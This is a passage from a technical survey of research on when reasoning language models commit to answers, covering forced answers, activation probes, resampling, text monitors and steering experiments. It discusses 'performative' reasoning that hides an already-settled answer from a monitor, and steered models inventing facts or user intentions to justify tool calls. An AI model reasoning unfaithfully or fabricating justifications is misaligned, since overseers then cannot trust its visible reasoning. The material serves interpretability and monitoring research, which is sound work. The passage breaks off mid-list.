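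Other models show the same behaviour on harder material. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scores the options of multiple-choice questions about images at five points in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong option had the highest score by the halfway point and kept it at every later check. Because the method checks only five points, it can miss a brief recovery between them.

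*Concise-9B* (2026) forces an answer every 2,048 tokens and measures the share of reasoning that comes after the answer has stopped changing. That share was 65% to 67% in traces that ended correctly and 59% in traces that ended wrongly. Stopping early would therefore preserve many errors as well as correct answers, but running to the end would not have fixed those errors.

### How the wording changes the score

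The score depends on the wordings the investigator chooses. In the replication, Zhang and colleagues compared complete endings such as "Verdict: yes" with the bare words "yes" and "no" at the same positions. The two versions of δ correlated at 0.994 or higher in every condition, but they favoured different answers at 11% of positions with the reworded prompt and 8% with "affirmative" and "negative".

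Two wordings can give almost perfectly correlated scores but different answers, because constant shifts don't affect correlation. If one wording adds 0.5 to every score δ, the correlation is exactly 1, but every score between −0.5 and 0 changes from "no" to "yes". Such a shift can also change the commitment time, which depends on when δ last changed sign.

Length can produce a shift of this kind because each additional token lowers the total log-probability of a wording, so a three-token answer tends to score below a one-token answer. Zhang and colleagues chose not to divide by length because the result would no longer be the probability of the wording. Commitment times are therefore worth computing and reporting under at least two sets of wordings.

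### Stopping on the score

The commitment time, like any lasting crossing, can be identified only in retrospect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that a monitor could apply during generation. The rule is to stop when the absolute value of δ is at least 2 and δ has kept the same sign for three positions. On the three parity conditions, the answer favoured at the stopping point matched the final answer 51% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. On the comparison question, it matched 95% of the time.

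The rule failed on parity because it stopped almost immediately. In the basic version, it stopped on average 43 tokens before an onset at token 43. The score already indicated high confidence at the start of the response, before the model had added any numbers, so that confidence was meaningless. The retrospective definition hides this problem because it discards every early lead that later reverses.

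Rules fitted to part of the replication's data did much better on the rest, matching the eventual answer 89% to 100% of the time. Each rule also required the response to have reached a set point, between 35% and 75% of its full length. This works for a five-line template but not for open-ended reasoning, whose length nobody knows in advance. Each test set had only 19 to 29 responses.

### Reading and steering the score

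Computing δ requires the model to process every wording at every position. Estimating it from activations the model has already computed takes less computation. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear readout to the activations at layer 21 of 36. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the true δ when the training and test responses used the same prompt format. When they trained it on two of the parity formats and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to 0.77 for the basic format, 0.73 for the changed answer words and 0.44 for the reworded prompt. Training on all three formats together restored it to about 0.95. The activations contain the information in each format, but a readout fitted to one prompt may fail on another.

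A readout can also succeed by tracking the model's position in the template, since the score grows more decisive towards the end. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the answer from the position by compressing the activations into two parts, one meant to carry the answer and the other the position. The answer part predicted δ better, but the position part still correlated with δ at 0.40 to 0.72, so the separation was incomplete.

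They also tried to change δ by steering along a readout direction at layer 24. At the greatest strength, δ moved the intended way at 68% of positions, compared with about half expected from a useless direction. It moved by 0.12 on average, having started an average of 2.58 from zero, which is enough to change a probability of 0.93 to 0.92. The favoured answer switched at 1.6% of positions, and none of the model's generated answers changed. A stronger or better-aimed vector might do more, but these results don't show that the direction controls the answer.

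### The jump in forced answers

Scalena and colleagues use the term *commitment boundary* for the sentence at which confidence in the forced answer jumps the most. The 4.6-fold ratio of the largest jump to the next, mentioned earlier, is the median over 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The boundary came much earlier in gemma-4-26B than in gpt-oss-20b, and its position varied more between models than between tasks.

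The paper's main text describes confidence as the probability of the most probable first token, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main text's version, the largest jump in confidence could in principle lead to a guess that the model later drops. This didn't happen in the AIME 2025 traces that Scalena and colleagues kept for a further test, where the forced answer at the boundary always matched the final one.

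Using only the first token can also confuse different answers, because 49 and 420 can both begin with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues discard traces in which a different answer shares its first token with the final answer. This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of gemma's traces on AIME 2025, so gemma's results there come from an unusual minority of its traces.

The reasoning before the boundary seems to contribute to the answer. Traces from gpt-oss-20b that passed through a confident temporary answer averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for those that went straight to the final one. Separate traces of the same problem also tended to visit the same temporary answers, which suggests that the model was considering real alternatives. But the boundary isn't marked in the text, and sentences that open with "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before.

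### Does the reasoning after the boundary matter?

Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little or no influence on the final answer. Their main evidence is that confidence stayed high after the boundary in all their traces. They also tested the claim by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, adding or subtracting up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

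Part of the gap between 61% and 95% may come from how much text the model was given, as well as its position. For the earlier numbers, Scalena and colleagues removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only the damaged text to work from. For the later numbers, they kept the whole trace, including an undamaged first part that often contains the answer.

Restoring the later text in the first condition wouldn't fix the comparison, because the model could then copy the answer from it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) measured this copying on school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Corrupting the last third of a worked solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. Most of the drop therefore came from corrupting the stated answer rather than the steps that produced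 it. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed a wrong final line over correct working in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% in a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Garcia did not test gpt-oss-20b, so it isn't clear how much copying affected the results for that model.

Heavy corruption after the boundary still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text can affect the answer. This doesn't show that the original text helped produce the answer, since a corrupted statement of the answer may itself have caused the change. The result fits the weaker claim that the later reasoning usually confirmed the answer but would have affected it if its content had been different.

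The definition of the boundary also makes later reasoning look unnecessary. If a model rechecks its work, finds a mistake and becomes confident in a new answer, the largest jump will often be at the correction, so the recheck counts as reasoning before the boundary. If the model finds no mistake, the recheck falls after the boundary and appears to have had no effect. Rechecking can still be useful in such cases, because it could have found a mistake.

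The choice of traces limits the claim further. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Arguably, none of the reasoning in those traces was needed for the answer, and the results of Datta and colleagues suggest that such cases are common, so including them would probably raise the share of redundant reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also dropped traces in which reasoning raised the confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes outputs that remained uncertain to the end, which are the most likely to lack a sharp boundary.

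Finally, the confidence comes from a forced ending that the model would not have written at that point. If such endings often fail early in a trace and work later, part of the jump in confidence may reflect the moment when a direct answer becomes a natural next step. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the ending pushes the model towards an answer when it might have kept reasoning, and that the later reasoning could have uses that don't show in the final answer, such as preparing for a follow-up question.

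### Detecting the boundary during generation

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for routine use, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to predict the result from the model's activations. After each sentence, a probe classifies the model as having no confident answer, a temporary answer or its final answer. It signals that the answer is final when it predicts "final" twice in a row. They trained the probes on MATH-500 and tested them on other problems from the same set, then on AIME 2025, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

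| Model | Test set | Detected | Fired early | Never fired | Median delay (share of trace) | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other three | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| gemma-4-26B | Other three | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% | 48% |
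| Qwen3-14B | Other three | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

The detection rates overstate how precisely the probes locate the boundary. According to the paper, a detection has to come within two sentences of the boundary, but a 98% detection rate under that definition is hard to reconcile with a median delay of 19% of the trace. The detected, early and missed shares add up to about 100% in most rows, so "detected" probably includes any firing after the boundary, however late. Qwen3-14B's probe fired exactly at the boundary in only 4% of traces on MATH-500, and gpt-oss-20b's in 27%.

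The figures for gemma on MATH-500 are doubtful for another reason. An appendix reports 95% detected, 5% early and none missed for the configuration that the paper calls its best and says it used throughout.

The probe's errors lower accuracy when its predictions are used to stop gpt-oss-20b early. On MATH-500, stopping at the first "final" prediction saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy of 80%, a drop of about 9 percentage points. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Both rules did better than cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, so the probe does pick up something about the individual trace. The tradeoff was much worse on the logic puzzles, where early stopping saved only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

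## Reading commitment from activations

Scalena and colleagues used probes to predict the result of a forced answer, but an investigator can also train a probe to predict the finished output. Such a probe can be very accurate even when the outcome is still open, so high accuracy alone does not show that the model has committed.

### Building a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activation vector *h* from one layer at one token and, with two outcomes, computes

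probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

*w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *w*·*h* is calculated by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible.

To test whether the outcome is readable before the response begins, investigators usually apply the probe at the end of the prompt, where a chat model's input has a few fixed tokens that open the model's turn. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tries several of these tokens and a range of layers, and compares them by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats until each fifth has been used for testing once. To follow a whole trace, investigators apply the probe at every token or at the end of every sentence.

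A probe for commitment should be trained with the model's own output as the label. If the model answers B and the correct answer is C, the label is B. A probe trained to output C would instead show whether the activations contain the correct answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trains its probes on success, so they predict whether the model will be right, not which answer it will give.

All outputs from one prompt should go together into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring tokens in a trace have similar activations and the same label, so a probe tested on tokens from its own training traces can score well by recognising the trace. The layer should also be chosen using data outside the final test set, because the best of 60 layers will look good partly by luck.

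A linear probe reads one token, but the token that reveals the outcome may be hundreds of tokens back. An *attention probe* reads the whole prefix. It learns a vector *q* that scores every token, turns the scores into weights and averages the activations:

*a*ᵢ = *e*^(*q*·*h*ᵢ) / Σ over *j* of *e*^(*q*·*h*ⱼ), and *z* = Σ over *i* of *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.

A linear classifier then predicts the outcome from *z*. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on prefixes of random length so that a single probe would work anywhere in the trace. On four-option questions from MMLU, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) predicted the model's final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions. A linear probe reached 31.9%, compared with about 28% for chance.

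That comparison shows that no single token reliably encodes the answer at every point of a long trace, but not that linear probes fail in general. The linear probe had to work at every position and used settings tuned for the attention probe, whereas the tool-call probes from the opening section read activations at one fixed position and did well.

An attention probe has more capacity, so it may compute the model's answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28.2%. But no probe can predict random labels on new questions, so this control mainly rules out a leak between training and test data. Training the same kind of probe on another model's activations for the same text would be a stronger test.

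### Probes, forced answers and a text monitor

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe, a forced answer and a text monitor as ways of predicting the final answer from a partial trace, on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed to favour, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. The questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

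They call reasoning *performative* if the model keeps writing as if undecided when its answer can already be read from its activations. To measure this, they fitted smooth curves to the probe's and the monitor's accuracy along the trace and averaged the difference between the two slopes. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 over the trace and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.95, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, and the difference is 0.50.

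| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's values show the contrast between recall and science questions described in the opening section. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose value on GPQA-Diamond is about half its value on MMLU. The GPT-OSS probe also transferred badly. Boppana and colleagues trained all the probes on MMLU, and on GPQA-Diamond the probes averaged 68% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS.

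The measure would give a score of zero to a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, because the slopes would be equal. The comparison is also uneven because the monitor was instructed not to solve the question. A reader allowed to solve an easy question could often guess the model's answer from the question alone. Part of the early gap may therefore reflect how predictable the answer was rather than anything the reasoning concealed.

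The probe's accuracy also seems to depend on model size. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion. A plausible reason is that larger models can answer more of the questions without working through them.

The probes can also be used to test whether visible changes of mind are real. Boppana and colleagues selected the 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. The monitor found backtracking, sudden realisations or reconsiderations in 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. The paper's abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces with large belief shifts, but a roughly twofold difference is weaker than that.

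It is less clear whether the model reconsiders close to when its belief shifts. A belief shift here is a change of 20 percentage points in the top answer's probability from one step to the next. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond the pattern disappeared, and changing the ten-step window or the 20-point threshold altered the results substantially.

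The number of tokens saved by early stopping depends on how confident the probe has to be. On MMLU, a 95% confidence threshold saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

### Prediction is not commitment

A probe can predict outcomes accurately before the outputs are committed. Suppose an investigator runs each of 100 prompts ten times. Half of the prompts lead to refusal in nine of the ten runs, and the other half lead to compliance in nine of ten. A probe that uses only the prompt to identify which half it belongs to predicts 900 of the 1,000 outcomes correctly, with an AUROC of 0.90. But if commitment requires one outcome to have a probability of at least 95%, none of the outputs is committed when the probe makes its prediction.

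If one of ten runs of a prompt ends differently from the other nine, no probe can identify it before the model samples its first token, because all ten runs have the same activations until then. The same is true later in the output. Two runs with the same prefix have the same activations at that prefix, and their outcomes differ only because of the tokens sampled afterwards. A probe can at most estimate the outcome's probability, which resampling also estimates.

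Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a real case with the same numbers. An agent tried ten times to fix each of two bugs in the web framework Django. It succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.50, which is chance, because all ten runs get the same score.

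AUROC compares pairs of runs, one of which failed and one of which succeeded. If *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC across tasks).

In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same task and contribute 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09. Of the other 82 pairs, 81 are ranked correctly, which contributes 0.81. With hundreds of tasks, *w* is close to zero. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of pairs came from different tasks, so the pooled figure gave almost no information about individual runs. On one dataset of about 80,000 runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task reached 0.945.

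Bulut found the same flaw in probes on mathematical reasoning. A measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the trace predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 outputs, as high as many published probes. He also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first few tokens of the reasoning, and its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among outputs for the same problem. Studies that sample only one output per problem can't make this second comparison, so they can't detect the flaw.

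### Comparing runs of the same prompt

The remedy is to sample each prompt many times, keep the prompts that produce both outcomes, and ask whether the probe ranks the runs correctly within each prompt. To combine prompts, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each one by its number of pairs:

within-task AUROC = Σ over tasks of *S* × *F* × *A* / Σ over tasks of *S* × *F*,

where *S* and *F* are the numbers of successful and failed runs of a task and *A* is the AUROC for that task alone. A probe that reads only the prompt always scores exactly 0.5.

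They applied this to linear probes on a coding agent's activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, keeping all attempts at a task in the same fold of the data. The probes' early signal was weak, as was that of the other monitors they tested, which had early within-task scores between 0.50 and 0.55. For one of the two models they probed, the test could reliably detect only scores above about 0.55, so it may have missed a faint signal. On one dataset, the within-task score of predictors based on an agent's visible behaviour rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. We would expect this rise if outcomes start open and settle during the run, but the later scores also cover a different set of runs because some have already ended.

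Other work controls for the prompt in different ways. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) ranks correct and incorrect traces of the same question and concludes that probes trained across questions pick up a good deal about the question itself. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the strictest control for refusal by using a single jailbreak prompt, with 100 samples from each of three models and a linear probe at each layer and several tokens. The outcome was much harder to read from Mistral-7B's activations than from the other two models', but the comparison is uncertain because Mistral-7B's outcomes were lopsided. With only one prompt, it is also unclear whether the probe would work on another.

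*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) paired a safe and an unsafe reasoning trace for each of 170 prompts. Many pairs open with the same words. Their activations are identical until the wording diverges, so the shared positions can't help a probe separate safe from unsafe traces.

A probe that predicts how different runs of the same prompt will end does not prove commitment. Once the runs diverge, the probe may only detect that one response began with "Sure" and another with "I can't". A classifier that reads only the words provides a baseline for how well the text alone predicts the outcome.

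The test also leaves out prompts that always end the same way, since they have no mixed pairs. In one of the agent datasets, this excluded 297 of 500 tasks. The outcomes of these prompts are the most likely to be settled from the start, and a probe's early prediction may be right for that reason. This could well be true of the easy MMLU questions in the study by Boppana and colleagues. Testing it would require sampling each question repeatedly, which they considered too expensive for models of that size.

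### An oracle that answers questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about activations inserted into its input, so it needs no new training for each outcome. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used one on Qwen3-8B with a question that the model nearly always gets wrong. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs under five system prompts, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6.

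Jo read the activations at layer 18 of 36 in 22 of these runs, 16 that ended in "walk" and 6 that ended in "drive". There were six reading sites:

- the start of the response;
- 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to the recommendation;
- just before the recommendation;
- the first tokens of the recommendation itself, as a check that the oracle works at all.

The check nearly failed. At the last site, where the answer is in the text, the oracle identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 runs when asked what answer the model was going to give, but in 11 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive. A negative result from an oracle therefore means little unless the same question wording has passed such a check.

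Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of the 22 runs (68%). On activations from unrelated prompts it answered "walk" only 17% of the time, so it had no general bias towards the word. It also wasn't copying nearby words, since it answered "walk" for five of the eight short spans that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk".

But the reading didn't distinguish the runs. The oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive". Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. That is possible, but the readings in the "drive" runs come from just before the model recommended driving, which leaves little room for a later change. A simpler explanation is that the oracle detected the question's pull toward walking, which is the same in every run. The unrelated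 prompts can't rule this out because they don't contain the question.

Jo calls the results preliminary. They come from one model, one question and one layer, and the rise in "walk" readings, from 6 of 16 at the start of the response to 10 of 16 just before the recommendation, could easily be due to chance. Resampling is more informative than the oracle in this case. Under each system prompt, with the thinking mode on or off, 85% to 100% of 20 sampled runs recommended walking, so that recommendation was already very likely before the model wrote anything.

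### Checking a probe against resampled rates

A probe is *calibrated* if the outcome occurs in 90% of the cases where it outputs 0.9. Boppana and colleagues found their DeepSeek-R1 probes well calibrated on both sets of questions, while the GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for identifying commitment.

A probe can look perfectly calibrated whether or not the model's outputs are committed. Suppose a probe gives a 0.9 probability of refusal at each of 100 prefixes, and 90 of the outputs end in refusal. Each prefix might lead to refusal in 90% of its continuations, in which case none of the outputs is committed yet. Or 90 of the prefixes might always lead to refusal and the other ten never, in which case every output is already committed and the probe does not distinguish the two groups.

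The probe's average squared error against the single outcomes is also the same in both cases, 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Resampling distinguishes them. With 50 continuations from each prefix, the average squared difference between the probe's estimate and the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.0018 in the first case, all of it from sampling noise, and still 0.09 in the second.

Very confident predictions are safer evidence of commitment. If a calibrated probe outputs 0.99 for a group of prefixes, their average rate is 0.99, so at most a tenth of them can have a rate of 0.90 or lower. If it outputs 0.90, all of them could. The 90% threshold that Boppana and colleagues used to select their most confident traces is therefore too low on its own to show that those answers were settled.

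An investigator can also train the probe directly on outcome rates estimated by resampling. Zur and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2 3B on ten multiple-choice maths questions. They estimated the outcome distribution at each token using the forking-paths method of Bigelow and colleagues, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activation at that token. At layer 8, the probe's error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.11, roughly the error from predicting a 70–30 split when the true split is 90–10. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, and assigning equal probability to every answer gave 1.53.

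They also trained a probe on Gemma-2 2B's activations for the same text, a control that Boppana and colleagues lacked. The probe's error was 0.19, comparable to predicting 63 to 37 for the same split. Most of the information is therefore available to any model given the text, and Llama's own activations add a little. That advantage is uncertain, because Gemma is smaller and may be worse at the maths.

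The larger weakness is that Zur and colleagues tested on held-out tokens rather than held-out questions. The outcome distribution barely changes between forks, so a probe can do well on a held-out token if it has seen the tokens on either side. Whether such a probe would work on a new question remains to be shown.

Their steering result, mentioned earlier, comes mainly from one of the questions. They built a vector from runs that ended in the correct answer and runs that didn't, and added it at every token from a given point onwards. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote "loss" and the outcome distribution swung to a wrong answer. After that, it almost never worked. Across tokens, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the correct answer's original probability. This fits the idea that a committed output is hard to change, although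 the correlation is with the probability of one answer and not with uncertainty itself.

Once trained, a probe of this kind can be used many times without further resampling. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) applies the same idea to whole traces. It uses resampling only to label the training data, and trains a model to estimate the resampled statistics from a single trace.

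### Forecasting the answer's activations

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) forecast a model's activations during its answer using only its activations on the prompt. They sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 user prompts and averaged the layer-18 activations over each answer. They then trained several kinds of forecaster. Some predict the average over possible answers, and others also predict how much the answers will vary.

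On new prompts from the same source as the training data, the best small neural network explained 88% of the variation in average activations between prompts, and a linear map explained 78%. A slightly simpler version of the network explained 87% on the same prompts, and 73% and 68% on two sets of prompts unlike the training data.

The forecast of variation is closer to the question of commitment, because it could flag a prompt whose outcome is still open before the model writes anything. In ranking prompts by how much their answers varied, the best forecaster reached a correlation of 0.83, but it overestimated the amount of variation by about half. On Gemma 4, the same type of forecaster had almost no ability to rank prompts. Activations can also vary a good deal while the outcome stays the same, for example across ten refusals in different words.

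He and Jiralerspong also trained probes on real answers to detect behaviours such as deception, then applied them to the forecasts. In all four groups of behaviours, one of their forecasters did better than probes that predicted the behaviour directly from the prompt, though some gains were small. Every answer to a prompt gets the same score, so these forecasts can identify risky prompts but not which answers will go wrong.

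Much of what activations predict may not be specific to the model that produced them. When He and Jiralerspong gave the forecaster activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, the forecaster still explained 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5's answers, compared with 86% from Qwen3.5's own activations. The prompt's topic, language and likely form of answer are the same for both models, and probably account for a large part of the forecast.

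## Testing a detected point by intervention

Probes and forced answers show where an outcome becomes predictable. To test whether the outcome depends on what they detected, an investigator has to change the text or the activations at that point and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, there are still several possible explanations, because a model can respond to a signal that plays no part in its ordinary outputs.

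### Signals that predict, change or normally determine the outcome

Suppose a model's activations consist of three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the model refuses whenever *x* + *z* is above 0. In ordinary runs, *x* is 1 or −1, *y* equals *x*, and *z* is 0.

A probe can read the outcome perfectly from *y*, but changing *y* does not affect the outcome. Setting *z* to 2 makes the model refuse every time, but *z* does not explain refusals in ordinary runs, where it never varies. Only *x* both predicts and determines the outcome in ordinary runs. The average activations (*x*, *y*, *z*) of refusing and compliant runs differ by (2, 2, 0). Subtracting that vector from a refusing run makes the model comply because it changes *x* from 1 to −1. The change to *y* has no effect.

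Real models show similar mismatches. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the prediction even though probes recovered little of the count. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions more generally that many probes can be equally accurate while reading different directions.

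The usual test of whether a model uses some information, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) puts it, is to remove or change that information selectively and check whether later computation changes as expected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that the change should be complete for the target property and leave unrelated information alone. None of the common interventions fully meets this standard:

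| Intervention | What the investigator does | What a changed outcome shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a sentence | Swaps a sentence in the prefix and resamples the rest | The outcome depends on that wording | The model may write the same idea again later |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the activations | The vector can change the outcome | The push may be far larger than any normal variation |
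| Removing a direction | Subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it | The outcome depended on something along that direction | The damage may spread, or other components may compensate |
| Copying activations | Inserts activations from a run that ended differently | The copied activations carry a difference that matters | They carry every other difference between the runs too |

Merrill and Srivastava's swap of attention-head activations is an example of copying.

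### Steering tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal for tool calls can change the model's choice. This signal agreed with the reading at the end of the reasoning just over 80% of the time. They also trained probes at later positions, up to the first token after the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set. About 5% of the way into the trace it dropped, and by the end it had returned to nearly 1.

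They suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by reasoning. But it may only reflect where the information is stored, since the model can still retrieve the earlier signal from the prompt through attention even when a probe on one reasoning token can't detect it. Resampling from prefixes that end during the dip would show whether the outcome had become uncertain again.

For steering, they took the average activation before reasoning on requests that led to a tool call, subtracted the average on requests that didn't, and used the difference as a vector *v*. They then replaced each activation *h* at one layer with

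*h* + α*v*,

where a positive α pushes towards a call and a negative one away from it. Each rate below comes from 100 held-out requests, with reasoning switched on. When2Call tests whether a model knows when to call a tool, and BFCL combines requests that fit the available tools with requests that don't.

| Model | Test set | Size of α | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
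| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

Steering with a control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, flipped no choices in any model or test set. The flips therefore don't come from just any disturbance of that size, although the control tested only one unrelated vector.

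The pushes were also much larger than normal variation. At α = 1, the vector would move the average "no call" activation exactly onto the average "call" activation. The smallest strength tested was α = 4, which flipped at most 16% of choices. In GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, suppression stayed at about 10% even when the strength tripled. These results show that the direction can change the choice, but they are weaker evidence that it determines the choice in ordinary runs.

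The flips also don't show when the model decided. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model processed the prompt and at every token it then generated. A vector that worked only on the last few tokens before the call could produce the same flips. Qwen3-4B's results suggest that the later tokens matter. At the highest strength, the vector flipped 18% to 29% of choices with reasoning off and 26% to 62% with reasoning on. Reasoning gives the vector more text to influence, which shouldn't matter much if the choice is already fixed before the reasoning starts.

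The vector may also change how the model interprets the request rather than which action it chooses. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music, but with steering it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. Since *v* compares different requests, it could partly encode "a suitable tool is available". If so, steering would lead the model to call the tool by making it wrongly register the tool as suitable.

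Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and classified the change. They agreed on the category for 161 of the flips towards a tool call. In 156 of those, the steered response either invented facts, parameter values or user intentions, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument. This happened in only 4 of 88 flips away from a tool call. Flips in this direction mostly showed prolonged hedging, wavering or a fluent argument for the new choice.

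Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning often rationalises an imposed decision. That describes the induced calls well, but a simple explanation for the difference between the two steering directions is that the model had originally declined to use a tool on every request where a call was induced. It had often declined because no tool fitted or details were missing, so making a call usually required it to invent something. The judges also knew the direction of steering, which may have influenced their labels.

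### When any push changes the answer

Random vectors sometimes change the outcome. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) steered five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They built the steering vector from activations just before the reasoning and applied it throughout the reasoning. They compared it with random vectors of the same length at right angles to it.

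The random vectors also flipped answers, and their flip rate generally levelled off near 50% as the strength increased. A model that can no longer reason and guesses between two answers will flip half the time, so a 50% flip rate on its own is weak evidence that the vector represents the answer. The probe's vector did better than the random ones in every case, most clearly in the larger models.

Strong steering also produced more outputs without a readable answer, and Cox and colleagues excluded these outputs when calculating flip rates. Suppose 45 of 100 steered outputs flip, 15 keep their answer and 40 are unreadable. The flip rate is 75% among the readable outputs but 45% among all 100.

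They also replaced the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, this changed more than half of every model's answers, although probes had predicted those answers with an AUROC of at least 0.988 before the reasoning began. A highly predictable answer can therefore still be easy to overturn with text the model didn't write. This doesn't contradict commitment as defined by resampling, which concerns only the continuations the model itself would write.

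### Comparing internal and written answers step by step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares when an answer appears inside the model with when it appears in the text. It covers nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems, and its method has three parts:

1. Split the trace into steps, at line breaks, sentence ends and words such as "therefore".
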